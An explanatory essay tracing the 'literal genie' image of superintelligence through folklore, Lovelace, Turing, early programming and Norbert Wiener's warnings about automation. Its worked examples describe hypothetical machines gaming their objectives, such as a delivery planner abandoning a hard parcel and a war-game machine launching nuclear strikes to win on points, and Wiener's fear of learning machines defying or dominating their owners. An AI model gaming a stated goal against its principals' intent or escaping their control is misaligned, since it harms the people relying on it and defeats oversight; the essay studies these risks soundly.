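# The "literal genie" image of superintelligence and its roots in early computing

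## What the literal genie is and how a computer follows instructions

The "literal genie" is an image, borrowed from folklore, of a very powerful artificial intelligence that carries out a request exactly as worded and ignores what the person meant. Writers on superintelligence, their name for a machine far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work, have used the image for decades. Members of the public also compare AI to genies. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors they choose for AI, has a separate category for "genie", and one respondent picked the genie from *Aladdin* because it does what it is told. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) use the word for any creature that grants wishes "exactly as worded" and leaves the wisher sorry.

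The literal genie model applies this picture to real machines. It is the view that a very capable machine would follow the wording of a request and disregard what the person meant. The view consists of three claims.

1. The machine does exactly what the request says.
2. It does not act on the speaker's intent, meaning what the person wanted, including any conditions that went unsaid.
3. It is powerful enough for the difference to matter.

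A pocket calculator does exactly what you tell it and ignores what you meant. If you type 12 × 10 when you meant 12 × 100, you get 120, but nobody worries about this because all a calculator can do is show you a number. Doing exactly what the words say is different from ignoring intent, since a lazy or spiteful servant can ignore what you meant without doing what you said either.

Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* repeats a joke from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores's 1987 book on AI that shows the gap between wording and intent in a small example. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes. When they ask where, the answer is "in the cells of the eggplant." The answer is true but useless to a person who wants a drink.

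Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, come closest to a formal definition. They imagine a "Golem Genie", named after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly as it is told. In one, a golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. Humanity must give the genie a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe. The genie has two properties, "superpower", the ability to reshape reality by methods nobody expected, and "literalness", which means that it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values" and violates common sense. Literalness, as they define it, combines exactness with disregard for intent. It is better to separate the two, because the evidence that computers are exact is overwhelming, while the evidence that a very capable machine would disregard intent is much more contested.

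It seems odd that a machine clever enough to rearrange the world would miss what a child would notice about a request. Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, describes this as a fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense." The claim about intent has two readings. In the first, the machine fails to work out what the speaker meant, which requires a superintelligence to be stupid. In the second, which does not require this, the machine understands what the speaker meant, but that knowledge does not affect what it does.

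### Four tales

The same few stories recur in this literature. Norbert Wiener retold three of them in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) and called magic "singularly literal-minded". AISafety.info's *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment?* groups King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice, literal genies and some golems as tales in which a character gets what they literally ask for and fails to foresee the consequences. That description is fair for Midas but fits the others less well.

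Midas, king of Phrygia, looks after the lost foster-father of the god Bacchus, and Bacchus offers him any gift he likes. In Ovid's version, which Utah State University's *Midas and the Golden Touch* translates word for word, he asks that whatever he touches with his body turn to gold. He tries it out on a twig, a stone and an apple, and is delighted. Then he sits down to dinner. The bread goes stiff in his hand and the wine runs over his lips as liquid gold. Hungry and parched, he begs for release, and in the passages that Theoi's *Midas* collects, the god lets him wash the power off in the river Pactolus. (Ovid has no daughter turning to gold. She does appear in modern retellings, such as the one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), where Midas illustrates the mismatch between a stated request and an intention.)

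Bacchus grants Midas's wish exactly as worded. A few more words, such as "whatever I touch with this stick", would have let Midas eat. Modern retellings tend to leave out that Bacchus sees the trouble coming and grants the wish anyway. In Ovid's version, he grieves that Midas had not asked for something better.

The apprentice in Goethe's ballad *Der Zauberlehrling* (1797) has a different problem, which is that he can't stop what he has started. While the old sorcerer is out, the apprentice uses a spell he has picked up to make a broom fetch water from the river for a bath. The broom quickly fills the tub and then every basin in the house, but the apprentice has forgotten the word that turns it back into an ordinary broom. He splits it with a hatchet, and then two brooms fetch water. The flooding stops only when the sorcerer returns.

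*Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) takes the story from Disney's film *Fantasia* and describes the broom as lacking any context beyond its instructions. This is partly right, since the original order included nothing about stopping when the tub was full. But in Goethe's version, the apprentice notices the omission and tries to fix it by shouting at the broom to stand still because they have had enough. A servant that took his words literally would have stopped then. The broom stops only for a password he has forgotten, so he has no way to turn it off.

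"The Fisherman and the Jinni", from the *Thousand and One Nights*, is the only one of the four tales with an actual genie, but it fits the image of the literal genie least well. In Edward Lane's translation, which Hivemind reprints as *The Story of the Fisherman*, a poor man casts his net four times and finally pulls up a brass bottle bearing Solomon's seal. He opens it and releases a jinni, a spirit of Arabic folklore, who says he is going to kill him. During his first hundred years under the sea, the jinni had meant to make his rescuer rich. For the next hundred he would have opened the treasures of the earth to him, and for four hundred more he would have granted him three wishes. Then he grew angry and vowed to kill whoever freed him, letting his rescuer choose only how to die. The fisherman says he doesn't believe the jinni could have fitted in the bottle. The jinni climbs back in to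 prove it, and the fisherman seals him inside.

Nobody makes a wish in the story of the fisherman and the jinni. The jinni's offer of three wishes lapsed long before the fisherman came along. The jinni understands that the man wants to stay alive, but is hostile to him.

In Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw* (1902), an English couple, the Whites, receive a dried paw that grants three wishes. Mr White can think of nothing he needs, so at his son Herbert's suggestion he wishes for £200 to clear the debt on the house. The next day, a man from Herbert's employers tells the couple that machinery at the works has killed Herbert, and that the firm admits no liability but will give them £200 in compensation. Later, Mrs White makes her husband wish their son alive again. When something knocks at the door that night, Mr White remembers the state of the body and uses the last wish before she can unbolt the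 door.

Midas's touch grants a wish literally, but the monkey's paw grants wishes in a way meant to cause harm. The £200 comes through a death, though it could have reached the family in a great many ways, most of which would have killed no one. A merely literal power would have had no reason to prefer the fatal one. The holy man who enchanted the paw, however, wanted to show that people who interfere with fate "did so to their sorrow." Its first owner used his third wish to ask for death. TV Tropes' *Jackass Genie*, an entry in a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, distinguishes a literal genie, which grants exactly what the wish states, from one that looks for the most nightmarish reading available. Careful wording is a defence against a literal genie but gives very little protection against one that wants to hurt you.

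### Why a computer executes the mistakes too

The rest of the image comes from computing. A modern computer is a stored-program machine, meaning it keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, both stored as numbers. The first published description of this design is a 1945 report by John von Neumann, which drew on work by the engineers John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert.

A toy version of a computer has a hundred memory cells, numbered 00 to 99, each holding a three-digit number. When the machine reads one of these numbers as an instruction, the first digit selects an operation and the other two select a cell. A 5 means "copy the number in that cell into the adder", a 1 means "add the number in that cell", a 2 means "subtract it", and a 3 means "copy the number in the adder into that cell". The number 000 means "stop". The program counter holds the number of the cell to read next.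 The machine does nothing except read that cell, add one to the counter, perform the operation and repeat.

Here is a program to add a price, in cell 10, to a delivery charge, in cell 11:

| Cell | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 510 | copy the price into the adder |
| 01 | 111 | add the delivery charge |
| 02 | 312 | copy the result into cell 12 |
| 03 | 000 | stop |

With a price of 40 and a charge of 2, cell 12 ends up holding 42. If the programmer enters 211 in cell 01 by mistake instead of 111, the machine subtracts, and cell 12 ends up holding 38. Both are valid instructions, and none of the hundred cells records that the programmer wanted a total, so the machine has nothing to check the 38 against. Forgetting the 000 can be worse, because the counter moves on to cell 03 and the machine executes whatever number is there, which might be last week's price for another item.

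Real computers catch some mistakes. If no operation goes with the digit 7, the machine can halt at 711 and report an error, and the software that translates programming languages into machine instructions rejects a lot of invalid code before it runs. These checks find instructions that the machine cannot carry out, so they miss 211, which it can. A programmer could add a check that the total must never be lower than the price, which would catch the 211. That check puts one more piece of the programmer's intent into the memory, but the machine will apply it just as rigidly as any other instruction. If the shop later enters a discount as a negative delivery charge, the machine will reject a correct total.

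### Literal about steps and literal about goals

Suppose a delivery firm uses a program of this kind to drive its van to each address on a list, in order. A typist enters 41 Mill Lane instead of 14, so the van goes to 41. Such a program is literal about steps, meaning that it carries out each written instruction exactly. The result is annoying, but the van goes wrong only where the list is wrong, and anyone can find the error by checking the list against the order book.

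Now the firm replaces the program with a planner. Nobody gives the planner a route. The firm gives it an objective, a quantity to make as small as possible, which is the average time taken over the parcels it delivers. One morning there are ten parcels. Nine take 1 hour each and the tenth, for a farm at the end of a bad road, takes 11. Delivering all of them gives an average of

(9 × 1 + 11) / 10 = 2 hours.

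If the planner leaves the farm's parcel at the depot, the average falls to 9 / 9 = 1 hour, so it does. Dropping one of the easy parcels instead would raise the average to 19 / 9, or about 2.1 hours. Without the farm's parcel, delivering all nine easy parcels and delivering just one both give an average of 1 hour, so nothing in the objective favours serving the other eight customers.

This planner chooses its own means, but it is literal about goals and does not pursue anything the speaker left out. Nobody at the firm wrote "abandon the awkward parcel", so proofreading the code won't turn up that instruction.

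The firm might try to fix this by counting every undelivered parcel as if it had taken 24 hours. Abandoning the farm's parcel would then give an average of (9 + 24) / 10 = 3.3 hours, which is worse than 2, so the planner delivers it. But delivering a parcel that takes 30 hours would give an average of 3.9, so the planner would abandon that one. The firm wanted every parcel delivered, and delivered quickly. Making the delivery of all ten parcels a fixed condition solves this particular problem, but ordinary requests come with many more unspoken conditions. Schneier on Security gives the example of asking a friend for coffee. You don't specify that the friend should not bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger, and the piece argues that nobody could list every such exception in advance.

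The tales divide along this line too. Midas is the standard example of a badly specified goal, but his gift applies a single rule, that whatever he touches turns to gold. It never chooses a means, so it is closer to the van than to the planner. The monkey's paw is a planner, though a malicious one, because it has to find a way to bring £200 into the house.

The two kinds of literalness are easy to confuse because the planner is itself a stored program. Its instructions are, in effect, to list the possible plans, work out the average for each, and choose the plan with the lowest. The computer executes those steps with the same exactness that sent the van to 41 Mill Lane. A computer carries out every program's steps literally, but that doesn't mean every program pursues a goal literally. The firm could install a third program that estimates what the customers want from past orders and complaints,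 checks with the dispatcher when the estimate is shaky, and only then plans the route. The processor would carry out those instructions as rigidly as any others, and if the estimates were any good, the farm would get its parcel. "Computers do exactly what you tell them" is true of all three programs, so it can't settle whether a very capable machine would behave like a genie.

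## The exact machine in early programming, 1843 to the 1960s

People described the computer as an exact and obedient machine a century before anyone had built one. In the 1830s Charles Babbage, a Cambridge mathematician, planned the Analytical Engine, a mechanical calculator that could carry out any series of arithmetical operations. He never completed it. Ada Lovelace translated an article about it by Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, and published the translation in 1843 with her own notes. Lovelace wrote in *Notes by the Translator* that punched cards, like those that controlled the Jacquard loom, set the order of the operations and "compel the mechanism to act accordingly."

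Lovelace begins the famous passage in Note G by warning that people tend to overrate a new invention and then, in reaction, to undervalue it. She says the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform." It can follow mathematical analysis, but it can't anticipate new mathematical truths.

Lovelace's limit on the engine rules out less than it seems to, because people need to know the method but not the answer. She points out that the engine could work through formulas nobody had ever calculated. She thought it might even compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone could express the relations between notes as operations. Halpern, who criticized AI in The American Scholar, reads her sentence about orders as claiming both that the engine can do only what we know how to order and that it can do everything we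 know how to order. He thinks the second claim explains why computers keep doing things that look like thinking.

In Note A, Lovelace also anticipates the objection that people must still prepare the cards, and that even if the mechanism never errs, "the cards may give it wrong orders." She agrees, but she expects fewer errors than before, because listing operations is easier than working out the numbers by hand, and the same cards will then serve for an infinite number of cases. However, a mistake on the cards will affect all of those cases.

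Menabrea had written that the engine must exclude all trial and guesswork. In a footnote to the translation, *Sketch of The Analytical Engine*, Lovelace told readers not to take this too strictly, since the engine could discover "which of two or more possible contingencies has occurred" and change course. But somebody had to foresee the contingencies. In Babbage's design, a bell would ring when a quantity passed through zero or infinity, and the engine would then stop until an attendant restarted it. If the person preparing the cards had foreseen the case, the engine would instead move on to a different set of cards without ringing the bell.

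### Turing's lecture of 20 February 1947

In 1947 the mathematician Alan Turing was designing a computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. On 20 February he gave a talk about it to the London Mathematical Society (typescript, *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*; full text in *The Essential Turing*, 2004). No electronic stored-program computer worked until June 1948, so what he said about programming was mostly a forecast.

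A "computer" was still a person who did calculations for a living. Turing expected the ACE to do the work of about 10,000 human computers. A human computer could usually apply some common sense to judge how accurate an answer was, but with a digital computer, he said, "we can no longer rely on common sense."

He meant this fairly narrowly, as a point about rounding errors. Machines round their numbers, and over a long calculation the small errors can add up and make the answer worthless. A person who calculated that a ship weighed nine grams would recheck the sums, but a machine would print the result. Turing considered three substitutes for the human computer's common sense, all of which somebody had to plan. He wanted mathematicians to prove limits on the error. He also considered running the same job several times with different random rounding and comparing the results, but he thought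 this wasted machine time and left much in doubt. Finally, he wanted programmers to include frequent checks on relations that ought to hold, so that the ACE would stop when one failed and show which one on a row of neon bulbs.

The best-remembered line comes a little later, when Turing predicts that computers will make symbolic logic more useful. He calls the language of "instruction tables", his term for programs, a sort of symbolic logic. The machine interprets whatever it is told "without any sense of humour or sense of proportion", so unless people say exactly what they mean, "trouble is bound to result." Turing doesn't explain why humour and proportion matter, but a sense of humour helps a listener notice an absurd instruction, and a sense of proportion helps them notice when a small part of an instruction is about to wreck the rest.

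At this point Turing's remedy is a more exact language rather than a machine that would guess what the speaker meant. People could use any symbolic logic they liked, as long as the machine had instructions for interpreting it.

In the next paragraph, however, Turing starts to question the picture of the machine as a "slave". He grants that computers do only what people instruct them to do, in the sense that a computer that does anything else has made a mistake. Until then, people had used computers only for jobs they had thought out in detail and fully understood. Turing asks whether this always has to be so, and suggests setting up a machine whose instructions can modify themselves.

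In the toy machine described earlier, instruction 510 is a number like any other, so another instruction can add 1 to it. The next time the machine reaches that cell, it reads 511 and copies the number in cell 11 instead of the one in cell 10. By repeating these steps, a short program can work through a long list.

Turing has much bigger changes in mind. After the machine had run for some time, its instructions might have altered "out of all recognition" while it went on doing worthwhile calculations. Its makers would have to admit that they hadn't foreseen its progress. He compares the machine to a pupil who has learnt a lot from his master but added much more by his own work, and says that when this happens he would feel obliged to call the machine intelligent. (He also admits that letting a machine alter its own instructions "does not get us very far". It supplies a mechanism for learning,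 but it doesn't say what the changes should be.)

In this example the steps change, but Turing imagines that the machine might go on producing the kind of results its makers originally wanted, only more efficiently. He doesn't consider what would happen if they had described those results badly. At the end of the lecture, he does say that a machine must have contact with human beings so that it can "adapt itself to their standards." That suggests a machine could learn some of what people want without anyone writing it all down, but he only goes as far as proposing to start with chess, where the opponent's moves would provide the contact.

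### "Lady Lovelace's objection"

Three years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think, including one he named after Lovelace. He took her words from a 1949 book on calculating machines by the physicist Douglas Hartree. Hartree thought her remark left open whether someone could build electronic equipment that would "think for itself", or that would learn by something like a conditioned reflex. He called this a "stimulating and exciting question", though the machines of the time did not seem to have the ability.

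Turing agreed with Hartree and went further. A universal computer with enough memory and speed can imitate any machine that moves between definite states. If some such machine can learn, then the Analytical Engine, which was universal, could have learned too, given enough memory and speed and a suitable program. This is consistent with Lovelace's sentence, because if we know how to order a machine to learn, then learning is among the things we know how to order it to perform.

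Turing then considered another version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", largely because he had done his own calculations in a hurry. He thought the objection rests on the mistaken idea that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from its outputs what it would return for a number they hadn't tried.

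That program was as exact as any other, so exact machines can surprise people, often because they carry out consequences of an instruction that the programmer hadn't thought through. Turing also separates two kinds of mistake in the paper. An "error of functioning" is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine do something other than what its designer intended. An "error of conclusion" occurs when a machine that is working properly prints something false, as it would with Lovelace's wrongly ordered cards.

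Turing returns to Lovelace when he discusses learning machines, whose teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He says this makes it strange to insist that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do, and he points out in a footnote that her statement doesn't contain the word "only". Halpern calls the footnote "shabby", since Turing knew what she meant and used the word himself when he paraphrased her. Halpern is probably right about what Lovelace meant, but the footnote matters little to Turing's case. His case depends on whether people can give a machine instructions for learning, and her views couldn't settle that.

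It is harder to see how a machine could change its rules if they already describe everything it will ever do. Turing accepts that they do, but says the rules that change during learning are lesser, temporary ones, which the machine changes by following other rules that stay fixed. He suggests a parallel with the US Constitution, presumably because ordinary laws come and go under it. A learning machine therefore still follows its fixed rules as literally as a payroll program does, even though its teacher may have no idea what it will do next.

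### Finding out the hard way

The EDSAC, a stored-program computer that Maurice Wilkes and his colleagues built at Cambridge, first ran on 6 May 1949. Renwick (1949), the project's chief engineer, wrote in *The start of the EDSAC log* that it printed a table of squares in 2 minutes and 35 seconds. The next day the machine carried out a faulty program for printing prime numbers, and his entry reads "programme incorrect". A corrected version ran on 9 May and got as far as 1,500 in just under two hours.

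The machine itself was unreliable. On 21 May Renwick recorded that one of its arithmetical operations was going wrong on negative numbers, and faults put the machine out of use from 28 May until 19 June. When another prime program gave trouble on 23 May, he wrote "programme wrong ?". Users had to work out whether the program or the electronics had caused a bad result before they could learn anything from it. The exact machine of the textbooks is partly an idealisation, and programmers could be fairly sure that a mistake was theirs only after engineers had made the hardware more reliable.

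In a passage from his memoirs quoted in *The Discovery of Debugging*, Wilkes recalled that by June 1949 people had begun to see that getting a program right was harder than it had looked. On one of his trips between the EDSAC and the tape-punching equipment, he realised that he would spend a good part of the rest of his life "finding errors in my own programs". The wording is a recollection, and he told the story in a talk in 1979, thirty years after the event.

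The errors are better documented. Dr. Dobb's Journal (1999) describes a 1949 program by Wilkes with some instructions in the wrong order and others missing. He seems not to have checked it before or after the operator punched it. Campbell-Kelly (1990), in *The Airy Tape*, studied a paper tape of an uncorrected EDSAC program from 1949, probably the first serious application written for a stored-program computer. The tape helps show how little the early programmers had expected debugging to be a problem. They were among the best-informed people in the world on the subject, and they had assumed that saying exactly what they meant would be fairly easy.

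### "Garbage in, garbage out"

The lesson soon became a slogan, "garbage in, garbage out", whose earliest known printed use is in the *Hammond Times*, an Indiana newspaper, of 10 November 1957. Word Histories' *'garbage in, garbage out'* (2022) reproduces the article, which is about the US Army's computer programmers. One of them, Specialist William D. Mellin, explains that if a programmer makes mistakes, the machine will too, and that it can't correct them because "It can't think for itself."

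People now use the phrase mainly for bad data, but Mellin was talking about bad programs. The data meaning was in print by 1961. *GIGO (1961)* gives an example from July of that year, when Vice-Admiral John T. Hayward told the *Los Angeles Times* that a computer system was "only as good as the men who operate it." By 1964 a Cincinnati science writer had come across a longer version, GIGOAMS, for "garbage in, garbage out, at machine speed". The writer used it for questions to a computer that fail to get the particular information someone wants, which is quite close to the complaint about genies.

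Nobody knows who coined the phrase. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* reports that George Fuechsel, who taught IBM customers to use one of its computers, wrote in 2004 that he had come up with it in 1958 or 1959, though he wondered whether he really had. Books repeated his story as fact, but the 1957 Indiana article is older than his course and treats the phrase as everyday Army slang. An earlier use may well turn up, since Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, had traced the phrase back only to 1959, and the 1957 article was found later in a search of newspaper databases.

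Some people resented the slogan. In a December 1961 letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, reprinted by Word Histories, a reader named W. E. Patton wrote that data-processing people had coined the word "Gigo" to "defend their position". He argued that a proper system would include controls to make sure that the results were right. Patton has a point. A machine can't tell good instructions from bad, but it doesn't follow that the customer should suffer for the errors. "Garbage in, garbage out" makes it easy for the person who designed a system without checks to blame the person who typed in a wrong figure.

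Programmers also complained about the machine in verse. In *Programming*, a message to a mailing list about old computers, Nico (2016) quotes a poem from his early days in the job, "ca 1969". The speaker hates the machine and wishes somebody would sell it, because "it never does quite what I want / but only what I tell it". Nico dated the poem from memory nearly fifty years later, and the verse may be older. The poem includes the "only" that Lovelace left out, and uses it to complain. Other programmers tried to fix the problem by writing programs that corrected the user's errors.

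### A bill for $0.00

A favourite example of the exact machine's lack of sense is the computer that sends a customer a bill for zero. The following program is an invented illustration, not a documented case. It runs on the toy machine with one extra operation, 4, which means "print a bill for the amount in that cell". Cell 10 holds what a customer has been charged, in cents, and cell 11 holds what the customer has paid.

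| Cell | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 510 | copy the charges into the adder |
| 01 | 211 | subtract the payments |
| 02 | 312 | copy the balance into cell 12 |
| 03 | 412 | print a bill for the amount in cell 12 |
| 04 | 000 | stop |

A customer who has paid 600 cents of a 950-cent charge correctly gets a bill for $3.50. A customer who has paid the full 950 cents gets a bill for $0.00. The program's instructions and arithmetic are all correct, but the programmer was thinking about customers who owed money and didn't think to specify that a zero balance needs no bill.

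The result is more absurd if a second program sends a reminder to everyone whose total payments haven't gone up since the last bill. The customer sends nothing because they owe nothing, so they get a reminder to pay $0.00. Posting a cheque for $0.00 won't help if the program adds up the amounts received, because the total doesn't change.

Turing's 1950 paper contains the kind of instruction that would fix this. In his example, the machine jumps to another instruction if a certain position in the store contains 0, and otherwise continues in order. On the toy machine, let a 6 mean "if the adder holds 0, go next to the given cell". The programmer puts 605 in cell 03 and moves the last two instructions down by one, the bill to cell 04 and the stop to cell 05. When the balance is 0, the machine skips the bill and stops.

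Then someone rounds up and pays 960. The balance is −10, which isn't 0, so the machine prints a bill for −$0.10. The programmer can change the test to "0 or less", but then the customer isn't told that the firm owes them ten cents. Another customer pays a cent too little and gets a bill that costs more to post than it could bring in. Turing thought that rules of conduct could never cover every eventuality. He gave the simple example of a driver who knows to stop at red and go at green, but not what to do if a fault lights both.

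A clerk might well have handled all this without extra rules. Turing's human computer also follows fixed rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail", so a very strict office might have made the clerk write out the bill for $0.00. But the clerk would have noticed and probably told the manager. Babbage's bell was a crude version of this, since the engine had no means of working out what a zero meant to the customer but could stop and ring for someone who understood it.

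Anyone who reads the billing program with a zero balance in mind can find where the missing check belongs. Lovelace's cards, Mellin's slogan and the verse all describe this situation, in which the machine carries out only the steps people write, so people have to write the right ones. Turing's 1950 paper also contains the beginnings of a different arrangement. It describes learning as a search for behaviour that "will satisfy the teacher" or meet some other standard, and Turing had experimented with a simple machine that became more likely to repeat whatever had led up to a reward signal. With a machine like that, people write the test that the behaviour has to pass, and the machine finds the behaviour. Advice about writing every step correctly doesn't help much with choosing the test.

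## Norbert Wiener's warning that automation is literal-minded

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent much of the last fifteen years of his life warning people to be careful about what they ask machines to achieve. He named the study of control and communication in animals and machines "cybernetics". One of its main ideas is feedback, the use of an action's results to correct the next step, as when a driver sees the car drifting towards the kerb and turns the wheel.

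In its strongest form, Wiener's warning is that a machine pursues the aim people give it and ignores whatever they left out. Badly stated aims usually do little harm because people lack the power to do much damage, and because they notice when things go wrong and change course. A powerful machine that works too fast or too obscurely for anyone to notice problems removes both protections, so a badly stated aim can lead to disaster even if the machine neither malfunctions nor wishes anyone harm.

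Wiener took about fifteen years to reach this version of the warning. At first he thought only machines that can't learn were literal-minded, and he feared learning machines for a different reason.

### Two kinds of dangerous machine, 1949 to 1954

Wiener (1949) set out his fears in *The Machine Age*, an essay for the *New York Times*, which had asked him what the ultimate machine age was likely to be. The newspaper rejected two drafts and suggested combining them. Wiener declined, and the essay was not published in his lifetime. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his prediction that machines would do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do."

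"Ought to ask" also covers wanting the wrong thing. Suppose a town asks for a road through its only park, gets exactly the road it had in mind, and regrets it. A machine that understood everyone's intentions perfectly would still have built that road. In the 1954 revision of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), his book for a general audience, Wiener complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He gave the example of a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano but had no particular interest in the music, only in the mechanism.

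The 1949 essay treats learning machines separately, and they pose a different problem from machines that do exactly what they are asked. In a passage that Vice quotes, Wiener wrote that if people build machines that learn from experience, every degree of independence they give the machine is a degree of possible "defiance of our wishes".

In the 1954 edition, each problem has its own fairy tale. A machine that makes decisions but cannot learn will be "completely literal-minded", and Wiener calls this the Monkey's Paw type. The Bottled Djinnee type can learn and act on what it has learned, and nothing obliges it to decide as we would have. He also warns that a chess machine that can learn may turn without notice into a machine that does something else entirely, unless its builders have fixed the rules of chess so that learning can't alter them. In this scheme, learning frees a machine from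 being literal but may also lead it away from its original task.

Wiener applied the warning to human institutions as well as hardware. A Dominican friar, Dubarle, had imagined a machine that would govern a state in his *Le Monde* review of one of Wiener's books. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take over by itself, and that the real danger was people using it to control others. He added that armies, corporations and government bureaus are also machines, made of flesh and blood, and that they won't give us the right answers either unless we ask the right questions.

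Wiener was calmer in a 1952 paper on automatic machinery. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes him as saying that the machine's dangers are not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings." Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener later used as evidence, contrasts this with an "almost paranoid obsession" in Wiener's later years. According to Samuel, Wiener was calm partly because computers were so bulky compared with brains, but by 1981 engineers were promising a million circuit elements on a square centimetre of chip.

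The 1952 sentence is milder in tone than the later warnings but consistent with them, because a machine that embodies our stupidities and has no will of its own is very close to a literal genie.

### The argument of 1960

Wiener gave the fullest version of his argument in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The journal *Science* printed it the following May. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argues roughly as follows:

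1. Machines can do things their designers didn't foresee.
2. They can act faster than people can work out what they are doing.
3. People avoid disasters through feedback, so they need to find out that something is going wrong while they can still stop it.
4. Where they can't find out in time, the purpose they give the machine has to be right before it starts.

Wiener first disputes the popular saying that nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put in, which he says people often take to mean that a machine must always stay under human control. He points to checkers programs that learn, which can beat the people who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he accepts that in one sense the designer built all of this intelligence in, but argues that a designer who had foreseen all the machine's new habits should have had no trouble beating it.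 Turing had made much the same point about his little program at Manchester, whose answers nobody could predict.

For the second step, Wiener grants that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but he worries that they will understand it too late. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions a second for an hour, or 3.6 million in total, and a reviewer needs one minute to check each decision. At 480 a day, the review will take 7,500 working days, or about thirty years, and the machine will have finished its task long before then. Wiener says that criticism of the machine is possible in theory but may have no effect "until long after it is relevant."

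In the third step, Wiener explains why an off switch isn't enough by comparing two medical conditions. A paralysed patient can't move, while a patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up because he gets no reliable signals about the position of his limbs. People in charge of a fast machine may be in the second patient's position, because they have a working switch but don't know when to use it.

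Wiener then concludes that people need to be certain beforehand that the aim they give the machine is "the purpose which we really desire". People who quote this tend to drop his condition that it applies to machines we "cannot efficiently interfere" with once they have started, because their action is so fast and irrevocable. If we can interfere, the purpose only has to be good enough to begin with, and we can correct it as we go. People could interfere with most of the machines of 1960, but Wiener was arguing about what would happen as they handed over more of the correcting.

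### The bottle factory

Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory may bankrupt its owner by making an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener gives no figures, but it is easy to supply some. Say the factory makes 5,000 bottles a day and sells 1,000. The stock grows by 4,000 a day, so after 180 days it holds

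(5,000 − 1,000) × 180 = 720,000 unsold bottles.

If the owner shuts the factory that day, he will need another 720 days, nearly two years, to sell them. If a bottle costs 5 cents to make and sells for 10, the factory spends $250 a day and takes in $100, so the owner is $27,000 worse off after the 180 days, even though the factory met its objective every day.

A weakness of Wiener's example is that 720,000 bottles are hard to miss, since somebody has to keep finding places to put them. Six months is also a long time for a machine that is supposed to be too fast for us, and an owner who walked through the warehouse once a week would have caught the problem at 28,000 bottles. The example would be more convincing if the factory had been signing contracts to buy glass, since these can pile up unnoticed.

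Wiener's later version has no inattentive owner. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview of 24 February 1964, he says that automation makes it very easy to build a factory that can produce more than the whole market can consume. Every owner might watch his own warehouse carefully and still find that all his competitors had built the same factory.

### A war won on points

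Wiener expected that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, because they might kill everyone before it had enough experience. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do, and a war game needs rules for who has won. If those rules don't match what a country wants, Wiener warned, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of everything the country cares about, including its own survival.

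Here is an invented set of rules. A side scores 10 points for each enemy missile base it destroys and loses 5 points for each of its own bases. If it holds its fire, it scores 0. If it strikes first, it destroys 60 bases and loses 50 in the reply, for a score of

(60 × 10) − (50 × 5) = 350.

The machine strikes. The enemy's reply also destroys 40 cities, but cities don't appear in the rules, so the score is still 350.

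In *God and Golem*, Wiener says that the machine will pursue victory even if it means exterminating its own side, unless the people who program it include survival in the definition of victory. Suppose they subtract 100 points for each city lost. The same strike now scores 350 − 4,000 = −3,650, and the machine does not launch. But this depends on an estimate of how many cities would be lost. If somebody enters 3 instead of 40, the strike scores 350 − 300 = 50, and the machine launches.

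Wiener saw this second problem too. He pointed out that there were no experts in atomic war, because nobody had fought one in which both sides used the bomb, and that an official who underestimated the damage could pass for a patriot. But only the first version, in which the rules leave out the cities, is a case of literalness. A wrong estimate is a mistake about the facts, and a machine that understood its owners' wishes perfectly would still make it if they gave it the same number.

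Wiener had no direct evidence that anyone was building such a machine. In *God and Golem* he says only that he knows of nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia or the United States was toying with the idea, and he told *U.S. News & World Report* that he would be very surprised if they weren't. His argument is about what would happen if they built one, so it doesn't depend on such evidence. He put it more bluntly in the interview than he had before, saying that unless your criterion for winning is what you really want, you can make a computer that will "win the war technically and destroy everything."

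### The clever slave

The 1960 paper also compares machines with slaves. Wiener says that slavery is not only cruel but self-contradictory, because the owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to be useful but who also obeys. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", he writes, and he imagines that many clever Greek philosophers must have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them. He thinks the danger that machines will dominate us grows as they become more capable.

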